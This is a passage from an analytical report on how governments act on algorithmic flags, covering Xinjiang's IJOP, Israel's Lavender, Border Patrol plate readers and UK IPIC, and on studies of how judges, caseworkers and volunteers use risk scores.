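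In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony from an Oregon case that agents had used the app to scan a detained woman's face twice and had received two different names, at least one of which was wrong. One incident cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that not every match is definitive.

The change of setting also affects accuracy. Border officers can compare a passenger with photographs of the few hundred people on the same flight, taken in good light. At a false match rate of one in 10 million, a gallery of 300 faces would produce a wrong match about once in 33,000 searches. At the same rate, a search of 200 million faces would produce about 20 wrong matches. A higher match threshold can reduce that number, but the system would then miss more correct matches in pictures taken on a pavement.

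In November 2025 the border agency released a related app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law. According to 404 Media, the app showed the officer either a reference number with an instruction to contact ICE or an instruction not to detain the person, but no name. It disappeared from Google's store within weeks, but in 2026 the government planned to extend Mobile Fortify to local police. Departments with a "lead only" rule would then have to decide whether the rule also covers a federal app.

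## Leaked files, released documents and witnesses: Xinjiang, Gaza and border control

People arrested on a bad face recognition match can sue and obtain the detective's notes, but almost nobody in Xinjiang or Gaza can do the same. Few of the drivers picked out by the US Border Patrol ever learn that a computer flagged them. The agencies running these systems also do not let outside auditors examine them, so most public knowledge comes from leaked files, released documents and people willing to talk. The quality of that evidence varies widely.

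The evidence is most varied for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police system in Xinjiang that gathers data on residents and flags some of them to officials. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) first described it from procurement notices, official reports and interviews. Human Rights Watch then obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published classified bulletins about the platform, and in 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of detainees. Researchers obtained the notices, the app and the leaked files separately, and their main points agree, so a wholesale forgery is very unlikely.

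The account of Lavender, an Israeli military system, depends on six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to one journalist. People who took part in a practice are good witnesses that it existed, but less reliable on how common it was. The Associated Press (AP) based its account of the Border Patrol's number-plate programme on eight anonymous former officials and thousands of pages of records, including sworn testimony. The UK Home Office released the papers on its immigration enforcement tool, IPIC, so they are certainly authentic. Manuals show what staff see on their screens, but not how they respond to it.

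### What the Xinjiang platform looked for

The Xinjiang police began advertising contracts for the platform in August 2016. According to Human Rights Watch, it collected camera footage, the identifying addresses of phones and computers detected by wifi sensors, and number plates and identity card numbers from checkpoints. It also drew on vehicle, health, family planning, banking and legal records. Officials who visited people at home added anything they found unusual. One interviewee said officials would report a large collection of books unless the owner had an obvious reason for it, such as being a teacher.

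Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to reverse engineer the app and find out what the platform treated as suspicious. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), lists 36 "person types" that the code singled out for special attention, including people who had returned from abroad, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone or seldom used their front door. The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, among them WhatsApp and Viber. Some people came under suspicion for things they had not done themselves, such as a relative getting a new phone number.

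The app sent alerts to officials as "investigative missions". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the official received the dates and meter readings and had to find out why. The official chose from a drop-down menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation", then recorded whether the police should investigate further. Missions about borrowed cars, long trips abroad and phones that had disappeared from the network worked similarly. Up to this point the flag was a lead, because an official looked into it and could close the case.

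Checkpoint alerts could do more than prompt an investigation. When a checkpoint identified someone on a list, the code provided for three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Much of the system seemed to consist of simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. ICIJ described the platform as artificial intelligence that selects candidates for detention, and James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, called it a "cybernetic brain". The code gives little support for either description, though Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may do more. Even a more sophisticated model would have had the same base-rate problem, because terrorists are rare and many people borrow cars or switch off their phones.

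### The Megvii correction

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app, so it could not log in or see real data. It could not reproduce some screens, so it worked out their contents from the source code. This led to one mistake in the first edition of the report, published on 2 May 2019, which stated that the app used Face++, a face recognition product from the Chinese company Megvii, to compare people with their identity photographs. Megvii had denied any relationship with the platform the day before publication. It later added that its access logs showed no active use of the Face++ account in the code.

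Human Rights Watch's *Corrections* confirms that the Face++ code, which was in the app's log-in function, did not work. The organisation stopped highlighting the company's name in its recommendations. The correction does not affect the list of suspicious behaviour, which came from other parts of the app. It shows that code can contain features nobody uses. The "arrest immediately" option therefore proves only that the designers provided for such arrests. Establishing how often flags led to detention requires other evidence.

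### From flag to camp

The best such evidence is a secret bulletin dated 25 June 2017, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, which ICIJ published. It covers one week in four southern prefectures. The shares in the table are calculated from its totals. "Education and training" is the official term for the camps.

| What happened to people flagged, 19–25 June 2017 | People | Share |
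|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| All people flagged | 24,412 | 100% |

About 87% of those flagged went to a camp or a police cell, not counting the 5,508 people whom officials could not detain. The prefecture figures do not all add up to the totals, so the numbers may be off by a couple of hundred, too few to affect the overall pattern. In March 2019 the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, fewer than the number of people officials in these four prefectures had sent to the camps in one week.

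The bulletin expresses concern about the people who had got away. Some had moved, some had died while others went on using their documents, and students and public officials were "difficult to handle". The bulletin describes people who are hard to check as "risks within risks" and orders local authorities to track them down. In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, tells them to examine people more intensively. The bulletin does not address how many of the detained people were harmless. Local officials were also to choose a response, from "prevention and control" up to criminal detention, based on the labels attached to a person, so the platform's output affected how severely people were treated as well as who was selected.

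Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes the leaked list from Aksu prefecture, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, with the reasons for their detention. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number. When the researchers rang it, her sister answered. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list and did not accuse any of them of violence. About four in five of that 10% were listed because a relative was under suspicion.

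When Human Rights Watch checked the list, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives among the names, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. These checks are good evidence that the list is real. But it contains only detainees, so it cannot show how many flagged people officials did not detain.

### Tired officials

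An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the arrests had started with people accused of spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or rioting. Each area then received quotas, and officials began arresting drunks, street fighters and "people who are lazy" and accusing them of extremism. In the platform's early days, if an official marked a flagged person as suspicious, the village committee and the police took that person into custody.

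Later, officials rarely marked anyone. They had more tasks than they could do properly, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and closed the case if the answer was yes.

Hurried reviewers usually accept the machine's output, but here haste helped the villager, because accepting an innocent explanation was the easiest way to finish the task. The account comes from one unnamed person and may not hold for the whole region. The 2017 bulletin already contained complaints of "mediocre handling", which suggests that superiors had noticed the same habit and were trying to stop it.

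### Creep or design

The platform was probably a tool for detention from the start. In March 2016 its builder, the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, announced a government contract for a programme that would collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Officials had to act on the platform's lists the same day. Two local work reports from the period state that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Koops's definition of function creep requires a change that nobody properly acknowledges, but the authorities in Xinjiang explicitly ordered the detention of people from the lists.

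There is some evidence that predictive policing in Xinjiang began more mildly. In an October 2016 article, a police researcher described a data platform in one county of Kashgar prefecture. If a farmer who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit to check how he used it, and they lowered the alert level if they found no problem. Here the alert served only as an investigative lead. But the article did not name the platform, which may have been a separate system, and it described the procedure as the police wished to present it. Large-scale detention began in the same period, which leaves little time for a gradual shift from leads to detention.

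The term function creep better fits the later uses of the platform's data. Human Rights Watch found that officials used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and to pick model Party members. In Turpan they used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The same contractor built a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has many Hui Muslims, though its use there is unclear.

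According to The Tribune's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, AP obtained more than 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, through an intermediary. Landasoft had once been an agent for i2, IBM software that helps police analysts find connections in data. According to AP's findings in The Denver Gazette, the company copied i2 and made it the basis of a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that administrators there often graded people on a 100-point scale, with deductions for having a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or simply being Uyghur. IBM said that it had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police and had prohibited sales to them since 2015, but a sales ban could not have stopped a former partner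 from using a copy.

China rejects all of this. Its embassy in London called the leaked bulletins "pure fabrication and fake news", but Mulvenon, one of the experts who examined them for ICIJ, found that they followed the official templates exactly. The embassy also said that the camps were vocational training centres whose trainees kept their personal freedom, and credited the measures with three years without a terrorist incident. The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, does not target any ethnic group, and does only what Western countries also do. Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in the years before the campaign, but the absence of later attacks cannot show that the flags were accurate, since detaining people at random on the same scale might also have prevented attacks.

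### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's article *Lavender*, which described how the Israeli army chose people to bomb in Gaza. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about a system that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

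According to the officers, Lavender had previously been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to check why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If these accounts are right, the army removed a step of human review, and an investigative lead became a ground for lethal force.

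An officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of office work. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, the officer could catch a woman the system had wrongly marked, but not a man wrongly marked because he shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone.

*Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) also reported the 10% error rate, which is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Applied to 37,000 people, it gives 3,700 mistakes. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

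The sample also measured accuracy at only one setting of the system. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A 90% result at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one, because the names added are the doubtful cases.

Each error could kill many people besides the one wrongly marked. Two officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*. They said the army typically used unguided bombs that destroyed whole homes in these strikes.

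### The Israeli army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims. It told *The Guardian*, which had seen the testimony before publication, that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law.

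Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected militants and that analysts use it. They disagree about whether it estimates who is a militant and, above all, about how carefully anyone checked its results. Much of the denial concerns directives, while the officers described practice, so both could be accurate. When the Jacksonville Beach police arrested Robert Dillon, they too had an order that a face recognition match was only a lead. A tool may also not count as selecting targets "autonomously" if a person approves each one, even if that takes only 20 seconds.

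Some of the surrounding claims have gained support. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued at the start of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, which fits the testimony. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Abraham also identified the commander of Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book that called for machines to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The book shows that a senior officer saw human review as an obstacle before the war, but not what the army did during it.

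The figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 still rest on the officers' accounts, which Fortune (2024) could not verify when it covered them a day later. The officers had less reason to invent what they described because they had taken part in it, and some of it reflects badly on them. But they may have generalised from one unit or a few frantic weeks, and the army has not released logs that would show how long each approval took.

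### Stops for suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol uses number-plate readers to find drivers whose journeys look suspicious, according to the AP investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). An algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. A quick trip to the border region and back can be enough. Former officials said that a person then inspects the flag. AP could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a short visit.

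The Border Patrol often asks local police to make the stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they conceal the federal tip. The local officer follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, which usually happens soon. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Texas, testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Because the traffic offence is the legal ground for the stop, nobody has to show that the travel pattern justified any suspicion.

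Babb stopped Alek Schott near San Antonio in 2022. Federal agents had seen that Schott drove from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border, stayed overnight in a hotel and met a female colleague in the morning. He was on a business trip. Deputies held Schott beside the road for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. Babb's testimony and some of the text messages between the deputies and federal agents became public because Schott sued.

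In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was delivering parcels for a small trucking company, for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering because the truck contained thousands of dollars in cash. The company's owner said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck. The owner estimated the legal costs at $20,000. The flag led to the stop, but the officer based the arrest on the cash, which was ambiguous evidence.

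### How often the flags are right

A former agent who worked on the programme in California told AP that 85% of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing. None of the three gave a count of stops or searches.

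The highest figure, 85%, is hard to believe given how few drivers are likely to be smugglers. Suppose that one driver in 2,000 on a border highway carries contraband. For 85% of flagged drivers to be smugglers, the suspicious pattern must be more than 11,000 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. Even a 10% success rate would require it to be about 220 times as common. A short visit to the border region could hardly be so distinctive, so the California agent probably relied on other information as well, or remembered the successes better than the failures. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, could settle the question by publishing how many stops were requested and in how many of them officers found anything.

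The programme's secrecy hides its mistakes. Babb wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in police reports to conceal a tip from another agency. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing how it used its hidden readers. As with unreported face recognition matches, a defendant who does not know about the flag cannot challenge it. Drivers who go free after a fruitless search have even less reason to suspect that they were flagged.

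### A restriction that lapsed in practice

The Border Patrol's programme fits the definition of function creep well. It began about a decade ago to fight smuggling and illegal crossings near the border. A 2017 Department of Homeland Security policy document allowed hidden cameras for a set period during an investigation and said the agency would then remove them. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited the sites listed in more than two dozen permit applications in Arizona and found most of the hidden equipment still there. One camera in the Phoenix area was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others monitored traffic around Detroit.

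The number of users also grew. Federal grants under Operation Stonegarden pay for local police to buy plate readers and work overtime on border priorities. The grants came to $342 million over four years, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the next four. The Border Patrol for a time had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through the company Flock alone. Some counties in California and Illinois reported looking up plates for CBP, although both states ban sharing such data with federal immigration authorities. Flock told AP that it had paused its pilot programmes with the agency "for now".

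CBP said that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs its use of the readers, and declined for national security reasons to describe specific operations. It added that the law lets the Border Patrol operate anywhere in the United States. A former official compared the software to the hunches that agents had always formed about smugglers' routes. The comparison is fair for a single stop, but the cameras can also reconstruct the journeys of millions of drivers who have done nothing to attract attention, which an agent watching passing cars could not do. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency demanding details of the programme within days of AP's report, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

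### IPIC in the UK

The UK Home Office's tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which person caseworkers should deal with next and what action they should consider, including steps towards removing the person from the country. Its data include health, ethnicity and criminal convictions. Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and published its findings in October 2024.

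According to the manuals, a caseworker can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but must select a reason and write an explanation to reject it. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for organising work and says that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits. Privacy International fears that the design encourages officials to accept recommendations without proper scrutiny. In 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that had earlier found the police's gangs matrix unlawful.

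The extra work of disagreeing is a reason for concern, but its effect is uncertain. ICE officers also had to give reasons only when they rejected their software's recommendation, yet they often rejected it in order to detain people. A caseworker with a long queue and no strong view of the case would be more likely to accept the recommendation because that is quicker. The rate at which caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations would help show the effect, especially if the Home Office gave separate figures for recommendations to act against someone and recommendations to leave them alone.

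### Speed, disagreement and pressure for results

The evidence allows only a partial comparison of the working conditions behind the four systems.

| System | Time for a check | Cost of disagreeing | Pressure for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform | Action required the same day | Supervisors scored officials through the app, and the campaign also detained officials thought disloyal | Arrest quotas, according to one official |
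| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Unknown | Constant demands for more targets, according to one officer |
| Border Patrol plate readers | Unknown | Unknown | No known quota, but federal grants pay for local overtime |
| IPIC | Unknown | A written explanation | Unknown |

Pressure for results seems to have done more damage than speed alone. In Xinjiang, quotas led officials to arrest people who did not meet the original criteria, whereas officials let people go after later, hastier checks. In Israel, an intelligence officer quoted by Ynet said "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets. Commanders who want more names than careful analysis can supply can shorten the checks or lower the threshold, and the officers who spoke to Abraham described both.

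The consequences of disagreeing vary even more. A British caseworker has to write a few sentences, while an official in Xinjiang who cleared too many people risked being sent to a camp as a disloyal cadre, especially if he belonged to an ethnic minority. That threat makes it hard to believe that officials freely weighed each case. Some still cleared people by recording harmless answers that a supervisor would find hard to disprove.

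All four governments can point to a person who checks the software's output before coercive action. Of these sources, only the June 2017 bulletin records how often that check ended in detention. No comparable count is public for the Israeli, American or British system, although all three agencies presumably have the records to produce one.

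## Experiments and field studies: how people use a score

Governments that act on a computer's output usually promise that a person checks it first. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) groups the 41 policies in the survey that Dedyaev cites by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green doubted all three approaches because most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch a system's mistakes.

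Studies of how people use a score have mixed results. Volunteers in online experiments rely heavily on a score, while some judges ignore theirs. Call workers at a child protection hotline used a score but still rejected many of its errors.

### Guessing risk with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how a score changes people's estimates of risk. They trained software on the records of American felony defendants released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% had missed a court date or been arrested again. The software used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, earlier missed court dates, and the numbers of previous arrests and convictions. It was about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

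Green and Chen then recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of release. About 300 participants, chosen at random, also saw the software's estimate. The study scored each answer as 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimate and *o* is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% always scored 0.75, and an estimate of 0% scored 1 if the defendant kept to the terms and 0 if not. Participants earned more money for higher scores.

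| Who made the estimate | Average score (1 is perfect) | False positive rate at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the software's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The software alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the software's estimate helped, but people would have done better by copying it. On average, they moved 61% of the way from the answer they would have given alone to the software's estimate. For example, if people working alone put a defendant's risk at 30% and the software put it at 50%, people who saw both the profile and the estimate would answer about 42%. Participants could not tell how accurate the software was, and the more confident ones did worse.

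The defendant's race also affected how people used the estimate. When the software's figure was higher than their own, people moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white ones. The difference in the size of the increase was small, as people raised their estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones.

The table may make people look worse than they are. If violations were as common among the profiles as in the full data, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, which is better than the people working alone and about as good as those who saw the software's estimate. The profiles contained little to distinguish one defendant from another. A human reviewer is useful mainly for having information the software lacks, and the only such information in these profiles was race and sex. Fogliato, Chouldechova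 and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, also questioned how far such online studies generalise, because choices in their design affect the results.

In a second experiment, described in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions as well as estimates. Some decided whether to detain defendants, and others decided on government loans. The score made participants in the detention task react more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. It made those in the loan task more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid.

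This finding matters more for function creep than the first, because a more accurate estimate did not simply lead to a better decision. Judges and loan officers are supposed to weigh risk against other things, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need, but a score puts a number only on the risk. If officials react as the volunteers did, an agency could become harsher without changing a rule or a threshold.

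### Judges who went their own way

Judges in real courts have often resisted scores, especially lenient ones. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. The tool recommended immediate release without a money deposit for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back, according to research that Green and Chen summarise. In another Kentucky study, cited by Pruss (2023) in *Ghosting the Machine*, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

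Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia judges who saw a risk score at sentencing. Pruss reports that they found sharply different sentences for people whose scores fell just above and just below the low-risk cut-off. Because these people are nearly identical on paper, the difference is good evidence that the label influenced the judges. The judges also departed from the tool systematically. Their leniency spared young defendants some of the longer sentences that following the tool would have produced, but they also used their discretion to sentence Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

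A judge's disagreement with a score does not show that the judge considered it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a trial in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. In interim figures from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge deciding without the tool chose a signature bond in about 75% of cases and went against what the tool would have recommended in at least a fifth of cases. An agency that found this disagreement rate in its records might take it for careful review, even though the judge had not seen the scores. Only comparing cases with and without scores can show what the scores changed.

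Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the risk assessment instrument that the state's sentencing commission introduced in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. The instrument adds up points for factors such as age, sex and previous convictions, and uses the total, from 0 to 18, to classify defendants as low, typical or high risk. Judges never see the total. After receiving more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, the commission reduced the display to a small box on the sentencing form. The box reads "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. The commission hoped that "Additional Information" would prompt judges to order a background report, which might support an alternative to prison.

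Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. Only two judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several judges did not know where it was on the form. One telephoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe the instrument was in use in their county. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more interested than the rest, so the others are unlikely to have used it more. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

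After critics got the number removed, judges had little they could use to justify a longer sentence, though one judge pointed out that the label might still make a defendant seem dangerous. The label was also a poor lead, because many judges already habitually ordered reports always, never or only in serious cases, and nearly half thought the reports unhelpful.

### The Allegheny child welfare tool

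Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year on its child maltreatment hotline, more than it can investigate, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with that decision.

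*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that helps workers decide which calls about children to investigate. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of another call about the child. Both use public records on everyone connected with the call, including child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health data. The software converts each probability into a grade from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one. If any child's placement grade is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still, with a supervisor's approval, decide against an investigation.

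Officially, the score is used only for screening. The call worker sees it, and a supervisor becomes involved if the worker wants to reject a mandatory label. The social worker who visits the family then decides separately whether to open a case. A strong reason to keep the score out of that decision and out of court is that the placement model predicts what the authorities will do to a family. An investigator who saw a score of 19 and leaned towards removal would help make the prediction come true, and the removal would then count as evidence that the model was accurate.

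Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen had sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those in which the worker had no choice.

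| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct placement grade of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct placement grade of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Call workers clearly used the tool, since they investigated more of the highest-risk families than before. The total share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because there were only so many investigators. Workers also rejected a third of the mandatory labels, and were more likely to reject a label when it was wrong. They were best at noticing scores that were too low.

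The correction was only partial, as 57% of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory were still investigated. Most of the errors were small, though, so many of these families probably had a correct grade just below 18.

The method may also make the workers' decisions look better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from records that had changed since the call, for instance because officials had identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation can change these records, so a family's recalculated score could be higher partly because the worker had sent somebody to investigate. The researchers thought such changes affected the scores much less than the database fault did.

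The same data allow a partial check on whether the score was used only for screening. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, but for only 15% of the rest. Investigators who relied on the score shown to call workers would have treated the two groups alike, so through 2017 that score apparently did not decide what happened after the visit. Some investigators may still have seen it, and the data do not cover later years. The county could settle the matter by publishing a log of who has opened the scores.

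Green notes that the county has defended the tool by saying it has "few, if any" unintended adverse effects because workers are willing to use their own judgement. The results above partly support that defence for screening decisions. They do not settle whether an investigation that finds nothing harms the family, and even after the tool was introduced, 56% of investigations led to no services.

### Avon and Somerset

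*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, 2026) describes at least 23 predictive models built by Avon and Somerset Police in south-west England. The investigation, for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, drew on hundreds of pages of official documents. Some of the models used the Think Family Database, which the force and Bristol City Council launched in 2016. It holds police, housing, school and mental health records on close to half a million people.

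Two of those models began as a way to find vulnerable children by scoring children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to identify possible abusers, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. Safeguarding staff in schools could also see the scores.

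The police then wanted to use the same approach in all five council areas they cover. Negotiations for the other councils' data stalled, so the force stopped using Bristol's data too and relied on its own. Police records cover victims and offenders but contain little about school absence or family hardship. Council staff soon noticed that children they knew to be at risk had disappeared from the results. One wrote in an email that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars.

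Wilding and Burgess quote reactions from council staff, not police officers. One had regularly gone through the 30 names on a list, checked the details and emailed colleagues, but "kind of stopped doing that" because it took so long. Another would not have mentioned a score in a meeting for fear that it was wrong. The council stopped using both models in 2023 after staff called them "not fit for operational use". Neither the council nor the police seem to have kept a record of the reasons, and independent reviewers could not find the source code.

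Gary Davies, who used to lead the joint data team, said that the scores did little harm because staff neither understood nor valued them. He may be right about the caseworkers, but the list could still have harmed families after the check was abandoned if someone else acted on it. The missing records make it impossible to find out whether the police did.

The force also released performance data on 13 models. Eticas, an auditing firm, concluded that most of them wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. Over more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend. The police said they had never deployed that model and that an automatic audit had kept scoring it. Their Offender Management App performs much better, though it finds only one in three of the people who go on to offend. One in four of the people it flags do not offend, which makes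 it a respectable source of leads but a poor basis for action.

### What a high score does to a police officer

For *Algorithmic policing* (2022), Marciniak in 2018 interviewed seven officers from an unnamed, mid-sized English force that had scored suspects and offenders since 2016. Its software multiplied a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a harm score, which was 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. The seven were among the software's keenest users, so they cannot represent the whole force, but they are the officers one would most expect to defer to it.

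Officers checked the case files behind high scores and sometimes found mistakes. One woman was on a most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry, though they had never charged her. Officers noticed the error and removed her from the list.

The score still led detectives to give priority to arresting high scorers, even for minor offences. A manager explained that a suspected shoplifter was a priority because "they're a really nasty individual". The theft is the legal ground for such an arrest, much as a traffic offence is for a Border Patrol stop, but police use the score to choose which of many thieves to go out and find. Marciniak also worried that cuts to social services left officers with few ways to help the people at the top of the list, so arrests and court orders would become the usual response.

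### Why people defer to some scores and ignore others

| People | What they could see besides the score | What took the least effort | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers | A short profile, mostly the same facts | Copying the score | Moved about 60% of the way towards it |
| Pennsylvania judges | The defendant and the court file | Ignoring the label | Nearly all ignored it |
| Allegheny call workers, mandatory calls | The call and the county's records | Investigating | Investigated 66% |
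| Bristol council staff | Their own knowledge of the children | Leaving the list unread | Some stopped checking it |
| English police officers | The case files behind the score | Looking into the high scores | Looked into them and corrected some errors |

Busy people tend to take the easiest option, as officials in Xinjiang did, and a system's design determines whether that means acting on its output or ignoring it. Workload is the usual explanation for automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that time pressure can increase over-reliance, but the overworked employee in Bristol stopped using the list. A list of names has no effect unless someone uses it, so overload leads to neglect. Robodebt raised a debt unless the recipient successfully objected, so overload there produced more debts. Pennsylvania's judges faced a similar choice, because ordering a report could take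 60 days or more and ignoring the label took no time. One of them refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks on a computer program's suggestion.

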